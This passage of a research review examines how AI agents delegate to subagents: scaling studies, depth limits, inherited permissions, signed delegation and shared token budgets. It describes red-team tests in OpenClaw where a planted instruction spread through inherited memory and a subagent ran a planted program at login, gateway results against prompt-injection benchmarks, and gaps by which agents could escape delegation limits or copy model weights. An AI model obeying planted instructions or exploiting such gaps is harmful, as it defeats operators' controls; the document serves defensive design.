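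*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) explains this through the longest branch of the tree. Suppose a root agent takes 10 steps and starts four subagents, three that need 5 steps each and one that needs 30. The job takes as long as 40 steps, and adding subagents won't shorten it unless they take over part of the 30-step branch.

Useless subagents can make the measured speed-up look better. The four subagents and the root do 55 steps of work in the time it takes to do 40, a ratio of about 1.4. Adding four more subagents that each spend 30 steps repeating the same work would raise the ratio to about 4.4 without finishing the job any sooner. Moonshot's comparison with a single agent avoids this particular problem.

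### When more agents make the result worse

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and nine models. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

On financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Its members could search news and company filings in parallel. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse. The score fell from 56.8% to 28.2% with a coordinator and to 17.0% when the agents worked independently, a relative loss of 70%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it, whereas a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory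 that all of them could already see.

Gandhi and colleagues also used a Minecraft-style game but got the opposite result. Their agents had been trained to delegate, their harder tasks involved long chains of ingredients, and the tree could take more steps than the single agent. Kim and colleagues used models without such training, on tasks that sometimes needed only three actions. Whether subagents help therefore depends heavily on the task, the training and the number of steps allowed.

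Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that held generally, a limit on spawning would sacrifice less performance as models improved. But in Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game, the single agent scored 73% and the tree scored 96%. Kim and colleagues' statistical model also explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so 45% is better treated as a rough guide than a firm threshold.

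The same study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's records, not the increase in wrong answers. When the researchers compared the share of tasks that failed, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. At 1.3, a single agent's failure rate of 40% would become 52%. This factor varies by task. Calculated from the scores above, it is about 1.9 for independent agents on the planning benchmark and 0.57 for coordinated teams on financial analysis, where failures fell.

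In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as the number of agents increased, because repeated information and conflicting reasoning eventually outweighed the benefit of more perspectives. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, much as the Xerox worm's status messages did. A tree in which subagents report only to their parents can avoid much of this growth.

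*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, links such declines to messages that fill the context window and to failures that agents share. Subagents that run on the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so asking 20 of them the same question is much less informative than asking 20 independent experts.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) is one counterexample to the claim that large groups stop improving. It reports gains up to 128 agents on a web-research benchmark. Nobody assigned these agents subtasks. Each published its findings to a shared store, and the others built on whatever was useful. As the group grew, more of the correct answers relied on evidence that another agent had found. An agent that failed at every step published nothing, so it did little harm. In the comparison systems,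 returns diminished or turned negative, which the paper attributes to agents reading an unlimited amount of one another's output.

A total-instance limit of 20 would restrict a flat group like this, and might lose real capability.

### Delegation without a depth limit

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) built Lossless Context Management (LCM) into a coding agent called Volt. To prevent endless delegation, LCM requires a subagent to state which part of its work it will hand over and which part it will keep before it can start another. If the subagent can't say what it is keeping, the harness rejects the call and instructs the subagent to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that this makes a depth limit unnecessary, because each subagent takes on less work than the one before.

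The argument relies on well-founded recursion, an idea from mathematics. If each task's size is a positive whole number and every subagent receives a smaller task than its parent's, every chain of agents must end, because positive whole numbers cannot decrease forever. A chain that starts at size 25, for example, can contain at most 25 agents.

Requiring each agent to delegate less work than it received guarantees that delegation ends only if there is a smallest unit of work, such as one file. Otherwise, each agent could hand over half its task to the next without end. Even with a smallest unit, the tree can be deep. If each agent reviews one file and delegates the rest, a review of 1,000 files produces a chain of 1,000 agents.

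LCM's harness doesn't measure tasks in this way. It requires written descriptions of the work an agent delegates (delegated_scope) and the work it keeps (kept_work), but Ehrlich and Blackman describe no test that compares their sizes with the original task. An agent could therefore delegate an entire code review and write that it will keep "checking the result and writing a summary", and the next agent could do the same. Each would keep some work, but the review would never shrink, because the checking and summarising were added to it. This could happen even if no model intended to evade the rule, since both descriptions would sound reasonable.

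Some tasks can also grow as agents work on them. A subagent looking for the cause of one fault may find five more faults, so a task description written at the start may badly understate the work that remains.

A harness could enforce the idea more strictly by giving each agent a list of files and requiring any subagent's list to be shorter and contain no new files. The model doesn't have to judge anything, and an outsider could repeat the check from the records. This rule would work for reviewing files or classifying entries, but not for an open-ended request such as "Find out why customers are leaving".

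The rule also exempts the root agent, which may delegate without stating what it keeps, and read-only exploration agents, which don't need the check because they cannot start subagents. More importantly, the harness doesn't apply the rule when an agent splits its work among parallel siblings. Ehrlich and Blackman reason that siblings don't form a chain, but chains form anyway if those siblings can split their work in turn. An agent could give two siblings the whole task, each could do the same, and the number of agents would double at every layer.

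Volt has another tool, agentic_map, that starts a subagent for every item in a list, and those subagents can use the same tool. The researchers saw no endless recursion with it, which they attribute to each layer working on smaller items, although the written rule does not require the items to get smaller.

Even a rule that every subagent's task must be smaller than its parent's would not limit fan-out tightly. Suppose an agent with ten files starts ten subagents, each with a different set of nine, and every subagent continues in the same way until it has one file. Each task is smaller than its parent's, and no chain has more than ten agents, but the tree contains 6,235,301 agents. The rule would still need a cap on total instances.

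The experiment gives little evidence about the rule. Volt scored 74.8 on Oolong and Claude Code scored 70.3, both running Claude Opus 4.6. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation, but they credit Volt's advantage on long documents to a tool that sends each entry to the model in a separate call. Those calls have no tools and can't start agents, so the experiment probably did little to test the rule.

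### What a limit of one, two or three layers gives up

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) varied the depth limit and kept the rest of the system the same. They stored a long document in a programming environment, where the model could write code to examine it. The depth limit determined which calls the model could make on selected parts of the document. At depth 0, it could make none. At depth 1, it could call a plain model without tools. Only at depth 2 could it call something like a subagent, with its own environment and the ability to make further calls. Their depth 2 is therefore closer to one layer of subagents in a coding product than to two.

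| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5, questions about code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, research in 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, Oolong | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, Oolong with pairs of entries | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, average | 56.5 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
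| Qwen3-Coder, research in 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Oolong | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Oolong with pairs of entries | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, average | 43.2 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 41.5 |

With GPT-5, the first layer added about 10 points on average, the second 3 and the third 1. Average costs were between 39 and 53 cents a task at every depth and did not consistently rise with depth. Extra depth helped most clearly on questions that require comparing pairs of entries, where the score rose by 18 points between depths 1 and 3, but that test has only 20 questions.

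Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained nothing on average from extra layers. Zhang and colleagues explain that it often wrote faulty code and the extra layers spread the errors. But on the research task it gained 23 points from the second layer, so some users could lose a lot without that layer even though the average gain was zero.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested the same method with two other models and found no benefit from a second layer. On Oolong, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1% at depth 1 to 33.7% at depth 2. Kimi K2, which scored 86.6% without recursion, fell from 60% to 55%. On a simple search for a phrase in a long text, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. At depth 2, it sometimes ignored the text. For example, when asked for the "magic numbers" in the text,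 it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

Wang ran each test once on 20 questions, so a difference of five points can come from a single question. Many failures were also errors in the answer's format, which training might fix. Gandhi and colleagues did train their models to delegate, and their trees reached ten layers in the crafting game. They didn't compare depth limits, but the depths their agents chose varied by task. On Oolong-Real, nearly all the successful runs used one layer. On DeepDive, the agents used 2.9 layers on average for tasks that the single agent could also solve, and four, the most the harness allowed, for tasks that only the tree could solve.

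A limit of one might therefore have blocked some of the DeepDive successes. But their subtasks ran almost entirely in sequence, so a root agent could perhaps have started the same searches one after another, though the reports would then have filled its own context. Finding out would require running the same tasks with a lower limit.

Depth also matters for a theoretical reason. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to any fixed depth adds no more power than letting a single model summarise its context as it goes, so in theory a system limited to five layers can solve no more than a system limited to one. If depth can grow with the problem, a model with a modest context window can solve far harder problems, including some that take exponential time. But this result is about what is possible with unlimited time, and few users would pay for a computation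 that grows exponentially.

For the long-document tasks in these studies, forbidding spawning would lower GPT-5's scores by roughly 10 points, and the loss was often larger for the small models that Gandhi and colleagues trained. Allowing one layer would recover most of the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, scores were about 4 points lower with a limit of one than with a limit of three, and about 1 point lower with a limit of two, with much larger losses on a few kinds of task. The evidence for needing more than three layers comes mainly from the crafting game and DeepDive, where nobody tested a lower limit.

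None of these experiments ran a coding agent at depths one, two and three on the same software tasks with the same number of tokens, which is the comparison a regulator would need to choose a depth limit. Recursive Agent Harnesses, by Lumer and colleagues, used the subagents most like those in commercial products but did not vary depth. The instructions it prints for subagents do not mention spawning, so many runs may have used only one layer despite the limit of three. Kim and colleagues controlled the budget but compared kinds of team rather than depths.

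## Inherited permissions: what a subagent receives from its parent

A limit of one or two layers of subagents would keep most of their measured benefit, but it would not restrict what they may do. A root agent with a single subagent can still delete a company's database if either has the administrator's password. Developers control what a subagent may do through the permissions it receives from its parent. Researchers found that subagents in one widely used agent program received far more permissions than their tasks needed.

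### The subset rule

Attenuation, the rule that a subagent may receive only permissions its parent holds, has a short formal statement. If P(a) is the set of permissions that agent a holds, then for every parent and child

P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Because the rule applies at every step, an agent at depth 3 satisfies

P(depth 3) ⊆ P(depth 2) ⊆ P(depth 1) ⊆ P(root)

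No descendant can therefore hold a permission that the root lacks. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that act on their own initiative, extends this to several authorities. If an employer, a user and a parent agent each set firm boundaries, the agent may do only what all three allow.

A harness can enforce the rule by giving each subagent only the permissions that appear both in its parent's set and in a list for its role. Suppose a root agent manages a software project and starts a chain of three subagents:

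| Agent | Depth | Permissions listed for its role | Permissions it receives |
| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| Root | 0 | Set by the user | Read code, edit code, run tests, read customer records, send email |
| Lead | 1 | Read code, edit code, run tests, publish releases | Read code, edit code, run tests |
| Reviewer | 2 | Read code, run tests, read customer records | Read code, run tests |
| Checker | 3 | Read code, edit code | Read code |

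The lead cannot publish releases because the root cannot. The root can read customer records, but the reviewer cannot, because the lead doesn't have that permission to pass on. Claude Code is less strict, since a subagent there can start another that has tools the first one lacks.

The rule lets a child receive everything its parent has, so it doesn't limit depth. If each child had to receive fewer permissions than its parent, a tree whose root held five permissions could have at most five layers of subagents, and those in the fifth would have no permissions. This stricter rule still wouldn't limit how many subagents an agent could launch directly.

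### What subagents inherited in tests

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studies what happens after an attacker takes control of one agent in a multi-agent system, for example through instructions planted in a message. In the paper's formal model, each subagent has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree. The model describes each agent by its role, capabilities, memory and lifespan. Capabilities are mostly powers over other agents, such as starting a subagent, terminating one or assigning it work. A new subagent may inherit all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. It may exist for a single task or persist.

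A secure system in this model must satisfy three conditions. An agent may terminate only its own children, unless it is the root. A subagent may access only the memory that its inheritance setting allows. It may use only the tools and other resources that its role requires. These conditions don't imply the subset rule, because a role could require a tool that the parent lacks. Cai and colleagues add that rule later, as part of a proposed defence.

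The study tested version 3.13 of OpenClaw, mostly with its default settings but with command-line access turned on. It also compared OpenClaw's design with those of two other open-source agent programs, Agent Zero and Hermes.

| Failure | Demonstration in OpenClaw | Agent Zero and Hermes |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Inherited memory | A subagent followed a rule that the researchers had given only to the root | Limited to what the parent puts in the subagent's instructions |
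| Excess tools | A subagent with an unrelated first task ran a planted program and set it to start at login | Possible, but harder to exploit |
| Outdated information | The root's record still described a file as safe after a subagent had changed it | Present |
| Termination of a sibling | One subagent stopped another that the same parent had started | Does not apply |

In the memory test, the researchers told the root agent to read out a particular file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They had it start a subagent to tell jokes about history, without giving the subagent that instruction. When they sent the subagent a message containing "popcorn", it read out the file. An attacker's instruction in the root's memory could spread in the same way. If every subagent received a full copy of that memory, one planted sentence would reach all 155 subagents in a tree with three layers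 of subagents and a fan-out of five.

The test leaves some doubt about how the rule reached the subagent. Cai and colleagues say OpenClaw copied the parent's whole context, but OpenClaw also gives new subagents shared instruction files, and the root may have saved the rule in one of them. If it did, fixing only the copying of conversations might not solve the problem.

The researchers repeated the attacks with models from five other companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and the same failures occurred with all five. This supports their view that the fault lies mainly in the harness rather than the model. They give no success rates, so it is unclear how often the failures would occur in ordinary use. OpenClaw has since changed its subagent settings.

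Agent Zero and Hermes did better largely because they have fewer features. Their subagents handle one task each and start from instructions written for their role, so they have less to inherit. Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands. But neither program checks each tool call against a list for the subagent's role. Cai and colleagues warn that new features could bring the same failures.

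### The proposed defences

Cai and colleagues propose a registry outside the model to restrict tools and terminations. When an agent starts a subagent, the registry records what the subagent may do, and the harness checks every later action against that record. Under the subset rule, a parent cannot register a permission it doesn't hold. Nobody can change the record once the subagent has started, so a planted instruction cannot add permissions to it. But nobody can withdraw an individual permission either, so an operator who notices a mistake would have to stop the subagent.

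To limit the memory a subagent inherits, the researchers propose dividing the parent's context into labelled segments and passing on only those that the subagent's role entitles it to read. The "popcorn" rule would be labelled as part of the root's own work, so the joke-telling subagent would never receive it. This depends on accurate labelling, which the researchers leave for later work. If the harness labelled an attacker's instruction as public information, it would pass the instruction to every subagent.

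A shared log of every change or withdrawal would deal with outdated information, because a subagent would consult it before acting on anything it had inherited. A model might skip this step, so in the stronger version the harness checks the log before it saves any result. Cai and colleagues explain how each defence would have stopped the matching demonstration, but they don't report testing any of the defences.

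### What the subset rule leaves open

Even a harness that enforces the subset rule perfectly allows many agents to hold the same permission. Suppose a root agent may spend up to $100 and passes this permission to each of 155 subagents. No subagent can spend more than the root, but together the 156 agents can spend $15,600, because the rule only compares each agent with its parent and doesn't limit the total across all agents.

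It also doesn't prevent harmful combinations. Permission to read confidential documents is reasonable for many agents, and so is permission to send email, but an agent with both can leak the documents. Giving the two permissions to different subagents helps only if they can't communicate. Otherwise, the subagent that reads the documents can pass the text to the one that sends email, and neither exceeds the permissions its parent gave it.

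Memory is a third gap. A permission check would not have removed the "popcorn" instruction, because the instruction was not a permission, but the check would have stopped the subagent from opening the file if its role didn't allow that. Memory can also give a subagent access that the harness's list doesn't allow. For example, if a parent's notes include a password, a subagent that reads them can use it to log in.

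Permissions can also outlast the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts delegation limited by time and purpose with "ambient authority", which an agent can reuse across tasks. A subagent might receive a 30-day credential for a ten-minute code review. The credential satisfies the subset rule if the parent had the same access, but anyone who obtains it can use it until it expires.

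Withdrawing access is harder if several agents share a subagent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), another survey, describes VERA, a system that removes one delegation at a time and lets the subagent keep its access as long as another independent delegation is valid. This avoids interrupting legitimate work, but someone who wants to cut the subagent off completely has to find and remove every delegation.

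### The older debate about delegation depth

In the 1990s, the designers of SPKI, a digital certificate system, debated whether to limit how far holders could pass on a permission. An SPKI certificate is a signed statement that whoever holds a certain cryptographic key may do something, such as pass through a firewall. The holder may be able to sign another certificate giving someone else all or part of that permission. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) records three positions in the group.

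Some members wanted no control over delegation. Someone who may use a permission but not delegate it can still lend out the key, or set up a service that signs requests for other people, so a restriction would achieve little and might encourage people to share keys.

Others wanted a yes-or-no setting for whether a permission could be passed on. In Ellison's example, the US Commerce Department lets manufacturers declare their own cryptographic software exportable. It would not want them to pass on this power, because it wants a direct legal agreement with every company that has it. Supporters of a numeric setting wanted to control how widely a permission could spread.

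The group's original design used a number to limit how many layers deep a permission could be passed on, but the group eventually chose a yes-or-no setting for whether a holder could pass it on at all. Nobody could predict the right depth, since a holder might always need one more layer, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many recipients each holder can pass the permission to, so it controls the permission's spread only loosely.

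Both reasons apply to AI agents. Anthropic changed its default depth three times in 2026, and in the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, successful trees used about one layer on some tasks and four on others. A harness can also easily implement a yes-or-no setting by withholding the tool for starting subagents.

The case against any control is harder to rebut for agents than for people. Ellison's group assumed that users would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. A model has no comparable reason to protect a credential, and a planted instruction might cause it to reveal one. A harness can keep credentials out of the model's context, which is the nearest equivalent to hardware that prevents copying. But a subagent that is barred from delegating could still carry out requests from other agents, much like the signing service.

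The group also decided against separating the right to delegate a permission from the right to use it, because a delegator could get around the restriction by creating a second key and delegating the permission to it. An agent can do something similar by starting a subagent. A company that lets its root agent delegate the permission to issue refunds, but not issue them itself, gains little if the root can tell a subagent which refunds to issue.

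X.509, the certificate format that web browsers use to check a site's identity, kept a numeric limit on delegation. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for websites, and it can allow another authority to do the same. *path length constraint* (2025), a blog post, quotes the standard's definition of the limit as the maximum number of "non-self-issued intermediate certificates that may follow this certificate". An authority with a limit of zero can certify websites but cannot create another authority beneath it.

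This limit prevents an authority from passing on its power to people nobody above it has vetted. It doesn't restrict how many websites the authority certifies, so an authority with a limit of zero could still issue a million certificates. A numeric limit probably suits certificate authorities better than agents because organisations can plan their certificate chains in advance.

The limit also works only if the software that checks certificates counts correctly. Certificates that an authority issues to itself, for instance when it moves to a new key, don't count toward the limit, which the blog post describes as a way around it. *crypto/x509*, a correction to the cryptographic library BoringSSL, fixed a related error in which the software ignored a limit set on such a certificate. Software that creates certificates can make mistakes too. In 2020, m-j-jam pointed out in a bug report for the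 Go programming language, also titled *crypto/x509*, that Go let users put a path limit on certificates that did not belong to an authority, which the standard forbids.

### Signed delegation from a person

More recent designs focus less on depth and more on who gave an agent its permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way for an outside service, such as a bank, to check this before it acts on an agent's request. It uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user, as in an ordinary login, and another identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The user then signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two, sets out what the agent may do, and gives an expiry time or a way to revoke it.

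A signed list of permissions would be much better evidence of what the Beijing statement calls "explicit human approval" than a setting that a developer turned on months earlier. South and colleagues recognise that people who receive too many requests will approve them without reading, so they suggest that a model turn a plain instruction into exact rules, which the user reviews once. For example, the user might allow an agent to edit a project's files but not its financial folders, and the model would list which folders the agent may and may not edit.

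South and colleagues recommend restricting resources, such as files and databases, before restricting tasks. A system can list resources exactly, whereas a task such as "draft a financial report" could involve many different actions. Written instructions to the model can add detail, but South and colleagues consider them too ambiguous to rely on alone.

No experiment shows how well the proposal resists attacks, and the proposal mainly concerns one person and one agent. A tree of 155 subagents would need either 155 more tokens or one shared token that could not be used to tell them apart. Ibrahim and Li (2026) also object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, even if circumstances change.

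### Chains that start with a person

Ibrahim and Li would instead keep delegations in a central graph and consult it at every request. An agent may open a file only if a chain of delegations connects the agent to a person who may open that file. The agent also needs an active session in the part of the organisation the file belongs to. For example, if Bob delegates to an agent for one hour and the agent has a session in the engineering department, it can open an engineering folder that Bob can open, until the hour ends or someone removes the session.

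Ibrahim and Li's design distinguishes six types of delegation. A person may delegate everything, or only certain actions and resources. A delegation may also depend on a condition, expire at a set time, require several people's approval, or allow only a fixed number of further delegations. They treat this last type, a depth limit, as optional and leave it out of their core design.

Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent can gain access without an entitled person, a valid chain and an active session. This guarantee is weaker than the subset rule because it ties each agent's access to a person's permissions, not to its parent's. Suppose Alice can open files in both engineering and finance, but her planning agent has a session only in engineering. If a subagent obtained a session in finance, it could open files that its parent could not, and the proof would still hold. Ibrahim and Li leave the exact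 rules for narrowing permissions to each organisation.

The central graph makes it easy to withdraw access from a whole tree of agents. If Alice removes her delegation to the planning agent, all its descendants lose access at their next request, unless another chain of delegations gives them access. They may keep running and can still use anything outside the system.

Ibrahim and Li measured the system's speed, not its resistance to attack. They simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack with up to 1,200 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every scenario, although the average roughly doubled in the largest ones. That is fast enough for ordinary agents, but the simulated chains extended at most two steps beyond the first agent.

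### Blocking combinations of actions

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, enforces the subset rule and also tries to block harmful combinations. Every tool call passes through a gateway outside the model, which holds a signed record of the session's permissions. The record consists of permitted resources R, types of action A, classes of data D, and forbidden pairs of actions X. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines its record with the one for the subagent's role:

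S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)

The subagent receives only the permissions that both records contain, but is bound by the prohibitions in either. The gateway also tracks which types of action agents have taken during the session. If reading a confidential document and sending an external email form a forbidden pair, the gateway blocks the email once any agent has read the document. It can also block longer sequences in which an agent first copies the document somewhere else.

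Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that, for each forbidden outcome, the list contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The gateway must also process requests one at a time. Otherwise, two subagents could both pass the check before the gateway had recorded either action.

Muruaga tested the design on public benchmarks in which an attacker tries to misuse an agent's tools. The tests assumed that the attacker had already made the model request the harmful action, so the results depend on the gateway and not on the model's resistance.

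| Benchmark and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
| :- | -: | -: |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, data or money leaving the organisation | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway did worst against direct harm, which required only a single permitted action. An agent that may make payments can pay the wrong person, and a rule that only restricts types of action won't prevent it. The results also depend heavily on the list of forbidden pairs being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded. Writing such a list seems manageable for a small system. AgentDojo's office tasks involve eight types of action, which make 28 possible pairs. Muruaga prohibited seven of those pairs,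 along with eight longer sequences.

These restrictions reduced the share of tasks completed. Weighted by the number of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 84% of users' tasks without the gateway. With it, the model completed about 76% when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions, and 70% when the gateway refused them. This drop is substantial, but smaller than the drop from forbidding subagents in some of the experiments on delegation.

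The design has two other gaps. If the user's declared task requires both actions in a forbidden pair, the gateway can lift the prohibition for that session. It also doesn't track actions across sessions, so an agent could read a document in one session and send it in the next. The benchmarks are artificial, and Muruaga designed the additional attacks that tested the gateway's own rules, including the one on forbidden pairs. The gateway made the expected decision in all 99 constructed delegation chains, which had two to eight steps.

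Muruaga's gateway also enforces six ceilings, including one on depth and one on computing cost, but none on the number of agents. The proof that permissions and remaining risk cannot increase covers only a single chain of agents. If the gateway kept a separate account for each branch, ten siblings could each use the full amount their parent had left when it started them.

### Permissions compared with numbers

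For harms that one agent can cause with one or two actions, limiting permissions is much more effective than limiting the number of agents. Each of Cai and colleagues' demonstrations needed only a root agent and one or two subagents, so a depth limit of one and a concurrency limit of two would have allowed them all. Restricting the subagent's tools would have prevented the most serious one. In Muruaga's tests, the gateway stopped the data thefts without reducing the number of agents.

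The number of agents matters more when a harmful action looks the same as a permitted one. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of misusing a permission, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 3% with three agents and 79% with 155 (1 − 0.99^155 ≈ 0.79). Subagents running on the same model probably make related mistakes, so the real figures would differ, but more agents would still mean more opportunities for misuse. The number of agents also matters for actions that do little harm once but much more when repeated, such as sending unwanted email.

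As a replacement for a ban on self-replication, inherited permissions have an advantage over a cap on the number of agents. Under the subset rule, if the root agent cannot read the model's weights or rent a server, none of its descendants can either. A cap still allows the one agent needed to copy the weights. However, the developer has to recognise indirect routes. For example, an agent with internet access and a payment card may be able to rent a server even if no permission explicitly covers renting one.

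Outsiders can also enforce permissions more easily than limits on the number of agents. A bank or cloud provider can refuse a request and keep its own record without knowing how many agents the customer is running. To count the agents, it would need records from the customer's harness or the model provider.

A regulator that could enforce only one kind of limit should therefore start with permissions, especially access to model weights and outside computing power. The subset rule would still allow a million agents that can only read public web pages, which is hard to reconcile with a ban meant to prevent uncontrolled growth. Preventing that would require a cap on the total number of agents.

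## Budgets shared across a tree: tokens and the risk of harm

A budget that agents must divide among themselves can cap the total use of a whole tree of agents, which inherited permissions cannot do. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system whose four agents ran up a bill of $47,000 in late 2025. Two of the agents had spent eleven days asking each other for clarification before anyone noticed. A modest spending limit shared by the four agents would have stopped this early, whereas a depth limit of one and a concurrency limit of four would have allowed it. A shared budget can also cover the risk of harm, although risk is much harder to measure than spending.

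### Dividing a budget instead of copying it

Ye and Tan propose that every agent work under a contract that states its task, its tools, its deadline and how much it may consume. A parent can issue contracts to subagents, but their budgets must fit within its own. If a parent has a budget B and gives its k subagents budgets b_1 to b_k, then

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_k ≤ B

The rule applies separately to each resource, such as tokens, money or web searches. Suppose a root agent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 in reserve and gives three subagents 30,000 each. A subagent can divide its 30,000 among subagents of its own, but it cannot create more tokens. If it finishes after using 20,000, the other 10,000 return to a shared pool. All the agents in the tree together can use at most 100,000 tokens, however deep the tree grows.

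Attenuation alone would let a root agent with $100 and its 155 subagents spend $100 each. Under Ye and Tan's rule, they would share the $100, an average of about 64 cents each.

A conserved token budget also caps the number of agents, much as Ethereum's gas caps the number of calls in a transaction. If every subagent uses at least 5,000 tokens to read its instructions and tool descriptions, a budget of one million tokens can support at most 200 subagents, however they are arranged. A finished subagent that resumes work also draws on the budget, whereas a limit on total instances can miss it. But the cap on the number of agents depends on the minimum number of tokens each one uses. If a developer shortened the instructions so that a subagent needed only 500 tokens, the same budget could support 2,000.

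Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, with three agents that gathered material, analysed it and wrote a report. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total, but in one run an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness halted it. The harness could count a call's tokens only after the call finished, so it could block the next call but not shorten the current one. The finding of zero violations therefore applies to the tokens allocated, and actual use can still exceed an allocation by the size of one call.

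In another test, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461. The variance in the unlimited runs implies a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the saving. The agents solved 37 problems with limits and 42 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The limited agents also had half as many rounds of revision and received reminders of their remaining budget, so the test cannot separate the effect of the token cap from the effects of these other changes.

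### A catalogue of overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected reports of agents that had spent more than their users intended. The reports came from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either offered some kind of budget setting or had already received a complaint about runaway costs. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports.

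Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents in which a user reported an overrun, 28 are cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a control, and five are borderline. The largest documented loss was about $2,150. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop in the feature that condenses long conversations.

Khan places 11 of the 110 reports in a group for delegation to several agents, but does not say how many of those 11 are among the 63 confirmed incidents. The largest group, with 27 reports, concerns repeated retries, which a single agent can produce. The figure of 11 is also approximate, because a second person who classified the causes independently reached only moderate agreement with Khan (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much higher (0.837)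 on whether a report described a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a maintainer's comment or a feature request.

The catalogue shows that overruns keep happening, but not how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having such problems. A second search, which did not select projects by cost-related words, found similar reports in 12 of 20 projects. No developer in the catalogued cases prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

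### What the proposed fix prevented

The delegation failures often happen when several subagents share one budget. Each subagent checks the balance before it makes a call and subtracts what the call used afterwards. If they run at the same time, all of them can check before any of them subtracts.

Khan reproduced this with three subagents sharing a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. In all 30 trials, all three subagents found 60 units available and went ahead, spending 69 in total. In the other versions, the program set aside an estimated 31 units before each call.

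| How the subagents shared the budget | Budget | Calls made | Units spent | Trials over budget |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| One balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One balance, locked during each check | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Three separate shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Three separate shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock solves the problem by letting only one subagent at a time check the balance and reserve money from it. Khan's own fix is a small library for Rust, a programming language whose compiler can stop a program from copying a value. The compiler rejects code, before it runs, if it would let a parent use its original budget after splitting it, or let a subagent duplicate its share or spend it twice.

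Khan acknowledges that a correctly locked counter also kept every trial within budget, and that with a single agent a four-line Python counter did just as well. The advantage of the Rust version is that it doesn't depend on a programmer remembering the lock. Because the trials were nearly identical, the result of 30 out of 30 shows that the fault can occur, but can't be used to estimate how often it happens in real systems. None of the 21 projects is written in Rust, and Khan has no data on whether the library reduces overruns in practice.

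The table also shows that conservation can leave part of a budget unusable. Sixty units would cover two calls, but three shares of 20 cover none, because each is smaller than the amount a subagent has to reserve. Khan's default estimates reserved four to six times what calls used. A regulator who set a total budget would have to expect some of it to go unused, and companies would probably ask for a larger total to compensate.

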